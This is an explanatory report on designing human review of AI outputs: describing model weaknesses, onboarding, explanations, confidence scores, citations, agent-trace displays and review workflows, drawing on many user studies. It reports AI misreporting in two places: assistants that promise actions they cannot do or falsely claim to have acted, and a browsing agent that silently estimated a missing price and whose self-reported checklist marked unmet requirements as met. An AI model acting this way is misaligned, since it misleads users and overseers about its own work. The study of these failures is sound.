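A bad description would be "Accuracy is lower for applicants with high revenue variance." This may be true, but the officer can't tell how much variance counts as high, whether the model refuses or approves too many of these applicants, or which document to check.

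If the developer can fix the weakness, for example by giving the model a full year of statements, it should do that instead. Cabrera and colleagues point out that this isn't always practical, because the necessary data may be expensive and correcting one failure in a neural network can cause others. Descriptions are useful while the developer works on a fix, as long as it updates them when the model changes.

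### Reviews, satellite images and birds

Cabrera and colleagues tested descriptions of an AI's failures on 225 people recruited online, who each classified 30 items in one of three tasks. The AI was a mock-up, so the researchers could decide where it failed. It was right on 95% of the 20 ordinary items, 40% of the five items in one weak group, and 20% of the five in another.

| Task | Weak group, AI 40% right | Weak group, AI 20% right |
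|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a hotel review is real or fake | Reviews under 50 words | Reviews with more than three exclamation marks |
| Classify a satellite image | Clouds and glaciers | Meadows and golf courses |
| Identify a bird | Cactus wrens and house wrens | Red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers |

In each task, about 25 people worked without AI, about 25 saw the AI's answers, and about 25 saw the answers plus a description whenever an item belonged to a group on which the AI did poorly. For reviews, the description gave the AI's accuracy on that kind of review, such as 20%. For images, it showed how often the AI mixed up the two classes in question. Everyone who saw the AI's answers read that it was 90% accurate, although its true accuracy on the 30 items was 73%.

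People with descriptions were more accurate overall than people without AI in two tasks, by about 14 percentage points for reviews and 8 for birds. They were not significantly more accurate overall in any task than people who saw the AI without descriptions. The second comparison is the one that matters to a developer, because the bank will have the model either way. But with only 25 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

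The descriptions helped most clearly with the woodpeckers. People who saw only the AI's answers did worse on them than people with no AI, while people who also saw the descriptions did significantly better than those who saw only the answers. Participants could tell the two species apart, but without the description they tended to accept the AI's mistakes.

People were right about 90% of the time on satellite images without help. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that the descriptions added little because people could already see most of the AI's errors.

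The fake reviews caused the opposite problem, because people working without AI were right only 56% of the time, barely better than guessing. A description could convince people that the AI was probably wrong about a review full of exclamation marks, but rereading the review didn't help them decide whether it was fake. Descriptions made no significant difference in either weak group.

These participants could have ignored the text and reversed the AI's answer. Because a review is either real or fake, this would have made them right 80% of the time in one weak group and 60% in the other. The descriptions didn't include that advice, which is one reason Cabrera and colleagues think they weren't actionable enough. But a developer whose yes/no model was wrong 80% of the time on some group would reverse those outputs itself. The seasonal refusals are a more realistic case, because 60% of them are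 right and an officer who reversed them all would introduce more errors than they corrected. The officer needs evidence about each firm, and the description has to name a document that contains it.

### When the list is incomplete

Descriptions also seemed to help in a way Cabrera and colleagues hadn't expected, by leading people to rely more on the AI for items without a description, where it was nearly always right. On ordinary hotel reviews, people who saw descriptions were about seven points more accurate than people with the AI alone, though the researchers report no significant difference between these two groups. One explanation is that an AI seems more dependable once people can tell its errors from the rest of its work. The people who saw descriptions didn't report trusting the AI significantly more, so a developer might not detect the increased reliance with a survey.

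Greater reliance was safe in this experiment because the researchers had described both weak groups. A real developer's list will probably omit some weak groups. An officer who reads only about seasonal businesses may conclude that the recommendations for all other businesses are sound.

Whether that does harm depends on the officer. In the 900 other files, 60 recommendations are wrong and 840 are right, so under the scoring rule overriding helps only if c, the share of wrong recommendations the officer catches, is more than 14 times f, the share of right ones the officer overrides. The officer from the earlier examples catches 30% of the wrong recommendations and overrides 5% of the right ones. That ratio is only six, so the bank would do better if this officer accepted all 900 recommendations.

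Suppose a more careful officer overrides only 1% of correct recommendations and catches 30 of the 60 errors. Many of these errors concern firms that recently changed banks, because the model misses income paid into the old account, a weakness the developer doesn't know about. This officer is 50 times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a correct one, so their overrides are worth keeping.

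Suppose also that each officer catches 12 of the 40 seasonal errors before reading the description and 30 afterwards. The table shows the number of wrong decisions per 1,000.

| | No description | With the description, other files reviewed as before | With the description, all other recommendations accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier officer | 115 | 97 | 73 |
| Careful officer | 67 | 49 | 71 |

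If the description also leads the careful officer to stop checking other files, the bank makes more wrong decisions than it did with no description. An incomplete list therefore does the most harm when given to reviewers who were already finding errors the developer had missed. The developer could add that the list covers only known weaknesses and name the kinds of applicant it hasn't tested the model on, but Cabrera and colleagues didn't test whether this caveat keeps people checking. The bank can also report errors its officers find to the developer, who can add them to the list.

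### Onboarding with examples and learned rules

A reviewer can also learn a model's weaknesses from examples before starting work, which researchers call onboarding. This resembles the simulator training in which people saw an aid fail, but in onboarding an algorithm chooses examples to represent groups of cases.

Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, assumed that people decide whether to trust an AI by recalling the most similar case they have seen. Their algorithm searches for examples surrounded by similar cases that all call for the same choice, either using the AI or answering alone. It selects the teaching example that would most reduce the errors of someone who decides this way, then repeats the search.

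In a test of this, 150 people answered questions about Wikipedia passages. A simulated AI was always right on some of the 11 topics and always wrong on the others. One group of 50 worked through nine examples, received feedback and wrote down a lesson from each. For each of 15 new questions, they then either answered it themselves or let the AI answer, without seeing its answer first. Another 50 had no teaching but could see the AI's answers.

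The two groups scored almost the same, 58.2 and 57.6, on a 0-to-100 measure of how closely an answer matches the correct one. Only half of the taught group wrote accurate lessons, such as that the AI was bad at a certain topic. These 25 people scored 62.8, compared with 53.5 for the other 25 in that group. The lessons may have helped, but people who are good at spotting patterns may also be better at answering questions.

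The nine examples left out two of the topics, which allows a small test of an incomplete list. When people who had been taught with the examples let the AI answer, its answers scored about 51 on the topics they had studied and 43 on the two they hadn't. People who weren't taught showed no such gap. This could mean that teaching made people overconfident about the AI on other topics, but there were few questions on the missing topics, so the difference could be chance.

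Half the participants had failed to work out the pattern, so the next version described it in words. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) used an algorithm called IntegrAI. It uses records of how people perform alone and when they rely on the AI to search for groups of similar cases in which people would do better if they changed whether they relied on it. A language model then describes each group by comparing examples inside the group with examples outside it. The algorithm finds cases that the description wrongly includes or leaves out, and the language model revises the wording. In one illustration, "the highway during the night" became a clear, uncongested highway at night, because the first version also fitted busy roads.

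People then received a lesson on each group. They tried an example, learned whether they and the AI were right, and read the group's description and figures on how well people and the AI did on such cases. Afterwards they repeated the lessons they got wrong.

In one test, people looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs of roads. They were right 77.2% of the time with the AI and no lessons, and 82.6% with the lessons, a significant improvement. People who had the lessons also did better than the AI alone, which scored 79.0%, and decided faster, in about six seconds instead of eight.

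The other test used multiple-choice exam questions and GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. People using the AI scored 75.0% without lessons and 74.4% with them. They scored only 52.8% without the AI, so, as with the fake reviews, they often could not correct a wrong answer. The model's explanations also sometimes included expressions of doubt, which may already have shown people when to be careful.

Mozannar and colleagues also displayed the relevant rule and a recommendation to use or ignore the AI beside each matching case, but this didn't significantly improve accuracy in either test. On the exam questions, people who saw the recommendations without the lessons scored 69.8%, about five points below those who saw neither, and took six seconds longer per question. So even with a warning beside the florist's refusal, the officer may need to learn beforehand what the warning means and why to believe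 it.

### Language models

Stringham and colleagues investigated why teaching had failed with GPT-3.5. They found that its errors were concentrated enough to describe, which ruled out one possible explanation. In health questions, two subjects passed the cut-off and contained 36.7% of the errors. But stronger models may leave less to teach. Among school mathematics problems sorted by 49 skills, five skills passed the cut-off for GPT-3.5 and covered 37.6% of its errors. For the newer GPT-4o, only one skill passed, covering 11.2% of its errors.

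The descriptions were another weak point. Stringham and colleagues scored how well automatically written descriptions matched the known weak groups, on a scale from 1 to 5. IntegrAI's descriptions never scored above 3.25, a level at which descriptions often omit key details. Giving GPT-4o the wrong answers and asking what they had in common often worked better, though results varied widely between models.

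Stringham and colleagues then repeated the exam-question study with 20 people, using the 2023 descriptions, but asked participants only whether they would use the AI for each question. After teaching, 18 of the 20 were better at predicting the AI's failures. But they saw the same questions before and after, and the study had no untaught group for comparison, so practice may explain part of the gain.

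Prediction accuracy rose from 60% to 92% for elementary mathematics but fell from 64% to 12% for questions about moral scenarios. People seem to have applied descriptions to questions that didn't fit them. A loan officer could make the same mistake by treating a firm with falling sales as seasonal, so a description should include a way to check whether a case fits, such as asking whether sales fell and recovered at the same time last year.

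Knowing that a model is likely to fail doesn't give a reviewer the right answer either. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence. Seeing the AI's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions it got right, but made no significant difference on the 76 it got wrong.

Some failures of language models are much easier to describe. *Empty Commitments* (2026) examines assistants that promise to do things they can't do, such as set a reminder. When the models had no tools and no information about what they could do, 45.9% of their responses contained an empty promise or a false claim to have acted. The rate was 82.0% for requests to remember something and 18.8% for requests to monitor something. A developer could write: "This assistant can't store information for later.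 If it promises to remember something, record it yourself." The reviewer needs no expertise to recognise the case or to know what to do.

The description also has to match the deployer's version of the product. Giving the models a scheduling tool cut the overall failure rate to 14.8%, while a memory tool cut it to 28.8%. A developer that sells the same assistant with different tools therefore needs to measure failures and describe them separately for each version.

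## Showing reasons and confidence with each output in clinical decision support

A behaviour description covers a whole kind of case. A developer can also attach information to each output, such as a reason, a confidence score or a link to the evidence, so the reviewer sees it while deciding and doesn't have to remember it from training. American developers of medical software have an extra motive to do this, because their software may avoid regulation as a medical device if clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations.

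### How often clinicians follow wrong suggestions

Reasons and confidence shown with a suggestion have to overcome a strong tendency to follow it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed an AI system had produced. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

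| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made a large difference only when the suggestion was wrong, and even then the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the cases right.

A hospital can't use these figures to predict its own catch rate. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that the AI was simulated, that it was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and that the readings had no consequences for patients. It isn't clear whether these differences made the catch rate higher or lower than it would be in practice. Radiologists who see an error every three or four cases may grow suspicious, so they might follow a larger share of a better system's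 rare errors. A real system's mistakes could also be easier or harder to spot than simulated ones. The figures also compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so they don't show how many of the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions the radiologists would have misjudged without any suggestion.

The system's error rate also affects whether following it does harm overall. Someone who accepted all 40 suggestions would have been right 70% of the time, compared with about 62% for the inexperienced radiologists and about 71% for the very experienced ones. If the system had been wrong in only 5% of cases and the very experienced radiologists had behaved the same way, they would have been right about 80% of the time and the system 95%. Most of their errors would then have come from rejecting correct suggestions.

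Studies of more accurate systems report better results. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, primary-care physicians and medical students diagnosed ear infections more accurately with help from an invented AI that was right in 86% of cases. Sánchez also reviews a randomised trial of more than 100,000 women in Swedish breast screening, in which readers supported by a real AI system found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading. A system can therefore help overall even when its errors mislead its users.

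Telling clinicians that a suggestion comes from a machine doesn't seem to protect them from bad advice. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, gave 265 physicians eight chest X-rays with written advice, which was wrong for two of the X-rays. Human experts had written all the advice, but half the physicians were told it came from an AI. The label made no difference to their accuracy. Radiologists rated the "AI" advice as lower in quality, but it misled them just as often as advice labeled as human. In total, 42% of the internal and emergency medicine physicians and 28% of the radiologists got both misleading cases wrong.

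Training doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the trial described earlier, tested physicians who had 20 hours of AI training. Their first-choice diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time when GPT-4o's suggestions were error-free and 76.1% of the time when the suggestions contained planted errors in half the cases. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of the physicians consulted the chatbot, so the drop in accuracy among those who did was probably larger.

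### Heatmaps from a biased model

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether an explanation could help clinicians notice a bad suggestion. Their 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each case described a patient with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely the patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

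The clinicians assessed two cases alone, and their baseline accuracy was 73.0%. They then assessed six cases with a model's ratings. A standard model rated three of these cases, and models that the researchers had deliberately biased rated the other three. One biased model, for example, gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians also saw a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking the parts of the X-ray that influenced the model. The table shows the change from the baseline in percentage points.

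| | Rating only | Rating and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased models, clinicians who saw heatmaps did 2.3 points better than those who didn't (the table's figures are rounded), but the difference wasn't significant. The 95% confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the trial doesn't rule out a moderate benefit, but even a seven-point benefit would have left the clinicians about four points worse off than with no AI.

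These heatmaps should have been unusually revealing because, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, they explicitly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. To benefit, a clinician had to understand what the colours meant, know that a model can mistake a sign of old age for a sign of pneumonia, and notice that the highlighted area was irrelevant. The clinician then had to set the rating aside and diagnose the patient from the other evidence. Healthcare Dive reports that nearly 67% of participants didn't know that models could be systematically biased, so many may have had no reason to look for a problem.

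Better guidance would probably have helped. The clinicians were right 73% of the time on their own, so many could have made the diagnosis once they had discounted the rating. The fact that most of them lacked can be stated in one sentence. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may need more training with explanations, and that text might work better than images. A developer could write, "If the heatmap highlights anything outside the heart and lungs, set the rating aside and diagnose from the history and tests."

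But the trial didn't test such an instruction, and knowledge about AI often fails to change decisions. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of clinicians. The few that examined clinicians' knowledge of AI found that it had no effect on their performance or made it worse. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* also found in experiments that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions. The researchers didn't tell the physicians whether anyone had validated the system, and suspect the physicians assumed it was free of errors.

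The instruction could also raise the false override rate f, because a model can produce a strange heatmap and still be right. Sánchez notes that many explanations are approximations calculated after the model produces its output, and that different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same output.

If the developer knew about the age bias but couldn't correct it, it could warn clinicians that the model overestimates the likelihood of pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Clinicians could apply this warning much more easily than a heatmap, because the patient's age is in the record. Heatmaps would be most valuable for biases that the developer hasn't found, but the clinician would then have to recognise the problem without a warning.

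Other studies of explanations give mixed results. Of the 13 studies in Jackson and colleagues' review that measured performance, five found that explanations improved it, six found no effect and two found that explanations made it worse. This count gives small and large studies the same weight, and only two of the review's 45 studies took place in real clinical settings. The count also doesn't show opposite effects within the same study. In three studies, explanations tended to make clinicians more likely to accept the AI's wrong recommendations, yet two of these are among the five that found better performance overall. An explanation that makes every output more convincing can therefore raise accuracy while lowering the catch rate c, as the used-car experiment suggested.

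An explanation may also add little to a suggestion that is already useful. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Working alone, they were right 82.5% of the time. They were right 87.7% of the time with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a visual explanation. The increase from adding the explanation wasn't significant.

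### Confidence scores

A confidence score estimates how likely an output is to be right. The score is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the outputs with a score of 80% are right. Unlike a heatmap, a calibrated score lets the reviewer work out directly how strong the evidence against an output must be to justify overriding it. Under the earlier rule for equally harmful errors, overriding an output with a score of 90% requires evidence that is more than nine times as common among wrong outputs as among right ones. At a score of 60%, the evidence needs to be only more than 1.5 times as common.

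The confidence score usually comes from the same model as the output. A model that associates old age with pneumonia may give a high score to a pneumonia diagnosis for an 85-year-old who has heart failure. The high score then discourages the clinician from questioning the wrong diagnosis. The developer can check calibration on its own test cases, but it also needs to check it on patients like the hospital's, and separately for groups such as patients over 80.

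Researchers often recommend showing the system's confidence. Dratsch suggested showing the probability of each output, according to a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues noticed that physicians felt less sure of their diagnosis when it was wrong, and thought that showing the system's uncertainty might stop them from following advice they already doubted.

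There is less evidence that it works. Jackson and colleagues found only two studies that showed clinicians how certain the AI was. In one, this improved diagnosis overall, but performance fell when the AI expressed high certainty. In the other, experts benefited from explanations when the AI was uncertain, but non-experts didn't. The earlier trial where AI-trained physicians saw a traffic-light rating for each case is more encouraging. Those ratings came from three other language models, which may matter because a different model won't necessarily make the same mistake with the same confidence.

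A precise number can also mislead people when it is wrong. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents 15 written breast-imaging cases. Each case included a line such as "AI estimated malignancy risk: 70%" and a short interpretation. Half of the estimates the residents saw were wrong by 33 to 80 percentage points.

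Residents in their first three years recommended the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. For patients with cancer, the figure fell from 92% to 48%. The rate for more advanced residents hardly changed, at 90.7% with right estimates and 89.3% with wrong ones. The junior residents were less confident in the wrong estimates, but their median confidence only fell from 4 out of 5 to 3, while the advanced residents' fell from 5 to 1.

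This study was small and used invented cases without images. It also tested a risk estimate, not a score for the model's confidence in that estimate. A cancer risk of 50% might be based on data from thousands of similar patients or on almost none. A developer that displays a percentage should explain what it measures and how often estimates of that size have been right.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) directly compares scores with explanations, though outside medicine. People answered reasoning questions from the American law school admission test with one of four kinds of support.

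| Support | Agreed with the AI when it was right | Answered correctly when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and predicted probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The probabilities helped people recover from the AI's wrong answers but also made them reject more of its right ones, so overall accuracy hardly changed. The language model's explanations helped people recover from more wrong answers and accept more right ones. Judging by the overall figures, the AI was right on 60% of the questions, so only the people who read these explanations did better than they would have by always agreeing with it.

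The result probably depends on the task. Each question in this test contains everything needed to answer it, so people can check a written argument step by step, as Fok and Weld's account of verifiable explanations would predict. A clinician can't check a heatmap against the patient's true diagnosis in the same way.

### Links to the evidence

Chatbots often cite sources, which should make their answers easier to check, but citations can also persuade people who don't check them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions alone and then with a language model's help, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The table shows the results when the model disagreed with the physician's first answer.

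| | No supporting citation | Supporting citation |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right: switched to the model's answer | 34% | 77% |
| Physician right, model wrong: kept their own answer | 92% | 35% |

Physicians accepted both right and wrong advice much more often when it came with a citation. If the citations caused both changes, they would improve accuracy only where the model is right in more than 57% of these disagreements. But the researchers didn't add citations at random. They compared answers that a panel of physicians judged to be supported by their citations with answers that lacked such support, and the two sets may have differed in other ways, such as how plausible they sounded.

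Many people never open the sources. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) measured how people used references in several chatbots. ChatGPT's users checked references the most, but they hovered over them only about 22% of the time and clicked on them about 12% of the time. People were usually satisfied with the answers, even when a chatbot's references were less accurate.

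People told to "check the sources" may therefore not do it. Putting the evidence on the screen may work better. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites research in which people engaged more with sources built into the display, for example behind a dropdown button. The paper also warns that chatbots' citations can misrepresent the original or refer to sources that don't exist.

In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants checked AI-generated answers that contained known errors, using the full source document, passages that a search tool had picked from it, or a language model's explanation of whether the document supported the answer. They worked faster with the passages than with the full document and made decisions of similar quality. They also worked quickly with the explanations, but they trusted the AI too much and were less accurate, especially when the answers were long.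 For a hospital, this suggests quoting the sentence in the patient's notes that an output relies on.

Even showing a record's original wording has limits, because the software chooses which sentences to show. Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, tested software that underlines sentences in a child's records that match the criteria for autism, then suggests whether the child meets them. Clinicians were right in 57% of cases with the software and 67% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. When the software's suggestion was wrong, trainees never gave the right answer, while fully trained clinicians did so two thirds of the time. These last two figures are weak evidence because they rest on only about ten decisions. But the risk is plausible, since a trainee who reads mainly the sentences the software underlined may miss important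 behaviour it left unmarked.

### Checking the work of AI agents

Choosing what to show is harder with AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. The "reason" for an agent's answer is a record of everything it did, which can run to dozens of web pages and actions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check such work, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The agent was Microsoft's Magentic-UI, which uses a web browser on a person's behalf.

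In the first study, people used the ordinary display, a long list of steps with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price, so it estimated one, and only three of the six people noticed.

The second study tested three shorter displays. People recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text summary linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions. Each display came with different tasks, so task difficulty may explain some of the gap. But people's comments suggest another reason. They often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's overall approach looked sensible, and a flowchart shows the approach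 but hides mistakes within the steps.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built the checklist and assumptions into a new display and linked each item to the relevant step. In the third study, each person checked four answers with the new display and four with the old one. Half the answers were wrong.

| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time to identify a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
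| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People found errors faster with the new display, but they made only two more correct judgements out of 48. The reported averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so c was 54% both times. The two extra correct judgements came from right answers that people had rejected with the old display and accepted with the new one. The new display may therefore have lowered f, but it didn't help people catch more errors, and it made them surer of the errors they missed.

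The checklist may have contributed to that misplaced confidence. It relied on the agent's own account of its work, so a requirement that the agent wrongly recorded as met got a green tick. A developer could leave the boxes empty and ask the reviewer to tick each one after finding the evidence, although this would use up some of the time the display saves.

A checklist also can't help reviewers find a better source that the agent never opened. Several participants wondered whether the agent had missed such a source, and one participant said they could check particular facts but not whether the search was complete. The developer could tell reviewers which sources the agent tends to overlook, such as an official price list, and ask them to open those themselves.

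## Setting which cases are reviewed, in what order and with what effort

Even with a well-designed display, reviewers decide for themselves how carefully to check, and Skitka's "Verify" reminder made no significant difference. A developer can instead use the manual or the software to set which cases go to a person, whether the reviewer judges a case before seeing the output, how much work an override takes, and how much time each case gets.

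### Which cases go to a person

Under the scoring rule, reviewing outputs that are nearly always right can easily create more errors than it fixes. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) tested whether keeping such cases away from people helps. Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. They could search the web, and they earned 35 cents for each correct answer plus a chance of winning $20. GPT-4o, without internet access, supplied a calibrated probability that each statement was true.

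In the first stage, 1,501 people saw this probability for every statement. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the AI alone (73.3%), but they did better than the AI when its confidence was low and worse when it was high. When the AI's probability was 50%, people were right 62% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues found that people would have done better to follow the AI when its probability was below 33% or above 69%.

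The second stage compared five procedures. In two of them, the AI decided the statements it was confident about and people judged only the rest.

| Who decides | What people see about each statement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything | No AI probability | 68.9% |
| People decide everything | The AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People decide everything | One of three probability levels | 72.5% |
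| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest | No AI probability | 74.7% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest | The AI's probability | 74.9% |

When the AI decided the statements it was confident about, showing people its probability for the others made no significant difference. Sending people fewer statements also saved time. They spent about 45 seconds per statement when they judged every statement with the AI's probability shown. When the AI decided the confident cases, their time averaged about 20 seconds over all statements.

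People did worse than the AI on the confident cases mainly because they overrated their own judgment. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while getting people to weight the AI's probability correctly would add only 0.1 points. An instruction to "trust the model more" may therefore address the wrong problem. Showing officers how often their own past overrides were wrong might work better, though the experiment didn't test that.

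A better model leaves less for people to do. In August 2026, Agarwal and colleagues estimated what the results would be with GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model, with web search. The model alone was right on 86.4% of statements. The best procedure would send people 13.9% of statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, and would raise accuracy by only 0.4 points. If people reviewed every statement while seeing the model's probability, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. These predictions are based on how people behaved in the first stage and assume that people would respond to the new model's probabilities in the same way.

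A bank can't rely on the model's confidence alone to choose cases, because a credit model may refuse the florist with high confidence after three bad months. The developer should also send officers the kinds of case it knows the model handles badly, such as refusals of seasonal businesses. The less careful officer in the earlier example did best by using the description of seasonal businesses and accepting all other recommendations. Software that sends this officer only refusals of seasonal businesses would have the same effect, without relying on the officer to accept the rest.

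It would be the wrong choice for the careful officer in that example, who found errors the developer didn't know about. Even a bank with less careful officers should send them a random sample of the remaining files, or it may never discover a new weakness. The bank also needs legal advice before it removes people from any lending decisions, since the GDPR restricts solely automated decisions. If a person has to decide every case, the experiment suggests three levels of confidence work about as well as an exact probability.

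### Judging before seeing the output

A reviewer who sees the model's answer first may look for reasons to agree with it. Xu, Hu and colleagues tested this in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025) with 623 laypeople and 153 primary care physicians. The laypeople distinguished melanomas from harmless moles, and the physicians diagnosed a range of skin diseases. Each person assessed 12 images twice. Some judged each image without the AI's suggestion, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer. Others saw the suggestion first, then reconsidered with it hidden.

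The order didn't significantly affect final accuracy among laypeople or physicians. But Xu and colleagues also counted "deferential" participants, who got images right only when the AI was right. Showing the AI's answer first raised their share among laypeople by an average of 8.4 percentage points, although the increase wasn't significant after adjusting for other differences. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, for those who saw explanations written by a language model.

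*Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, describes clinicians as "noticeably more likely to defer" when the suggestion came first. The evidence for physicians is weaker than this wording suggests. The AI was wrong on only two or three images per physician, and physicians working alone put the right diagnosis first in only 11.5% of cases. At that rate, a physician without AI would have about a three in four chance of getting all of those images wrong. The count therefore can't distinguish physicians who deferred to the AI from those who didn't know the answer.

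Judging first can also make people cling to their own answer. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten datasets of decisions between two options, in areas such as skin cancer, fake videos and hotel reviews. When the AI contradicted a person's first answer and was right, the person switched only 34% of the time. When the AI was wrong, people kept their correct answer 80% of the time. In every 100 cases there were about 34 disagreements, and the AI was right in 21 of them. People ended up right in about 18 of the 34, so they would have done better by always switching to the AI's answer.

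Berger and colleagues propose a procedure in which nobody has to judge the AI's advice. One person decides without seeing the AI's answer. If their answer matches the AI's, it stands. If it doesn't, a second person, who also decides without AI advice, breaks the tie. This procedure was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving one person the AI's advice, as calculated from people's unaided answers in the same data.

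The procedure lowered the catch rate c by about 12 points, which is a problem for a developer who relies on the reviewer to catch mistakes. It also lowered the false override rate f by about 10 points. Accuracy rose because the AI was right 77% of the time, so the drop in false overrides applied to more cases than the drop in catches. If the same changes applied to the bank's model, which is right 90% of the time, the bank would make about 94 fewer false overrides per 1,000 files and miss about 12 more of the model's errors.

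The procedure also needs more staff. A second person had to decide 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the data, so the comparison is partly between two people's work and one person's. With a strong second person, the procedure beat AI advice by 6 to 17 points, depending on the first person's ability, but with a weak one it did 1 to 3 points worse. A bank could have junior officers judge first and keep its senior officers for the disagreements.

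A simpler option is a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people think before they accept an answer. For example, the software might ask reviewers for their own answer before showing its recommendation, or delay the recommendation. Buçinca and colleagues found in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) that such steps reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did. However, people tended to like and trust a system less when its design improved their performance, and those who enjoy demanding thinking benefited most. A 30-second delay on each of 1,000 files also adds more than eight hours, so a bank might well ask the developer to switch it off.

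### How much work an override takes

Requiring extra work to override an AI discourages overrides, including mistaken ones. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment with 2,784 people that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites. Participants saw ten tables from companies' emissions reports, each with a figure supposedly extracted by an AI but actually prepared by the researchers, and decided whether the figure was correct. To reject a figure, half the participants only had to mark it as wrong, while the other half also had to type in the correct value.

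Those who had to type the value made fewer corrections because of the extra work. They accepted more wrong figures, so c fell, but they also rejected fewer right ones, so f fell too. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, though the difference disappeared after adjusting for participants' characteristics and the time they took.

Beck and colleagues measured this on seven tables, four of which had a wrong figure, so missed errors had a large effect on accuracy. At the bank, only 10% of recommendations are wrong. If the extra work changed c and f by the same amounts there, it would improve accuracy, because the fall in f would apply to nine files in ten. But f may have been unusually high in this experiment, because one correct figure looked wrong to people who didn't know a technical accounting rule. Only 21% of participants judged it correctly.

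The type of error affected how many errors people caught far more than the extra typing did. People caught 82% of figures with wrong digits and about 77% of those from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules to spot, even though a summary of the rules was on screen.

Beck and colleagues also made the first three figures all correct for some people and all wrong for others, but this had no meaningful effect on how people judged the other seven. That seems to conflict with the simulator studies, in which people who had seen an aid fail checked more or missed fewer faults. One difference is that Bahner's trainees were told how well they had detected each set of faults, whereas people checking the tables had to notice the errors themselves. A developer who uses failures in training should therefore point them out.

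A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate 10% of participants, on top of a fee of £1.95, made no meaningful difference either. It may have been too small or too hard to win. It also couldn't help people who didn't understand the reporting rules. Similarly, paying bank officers for accuracy wouldn't help if they didn't have the documents they need.

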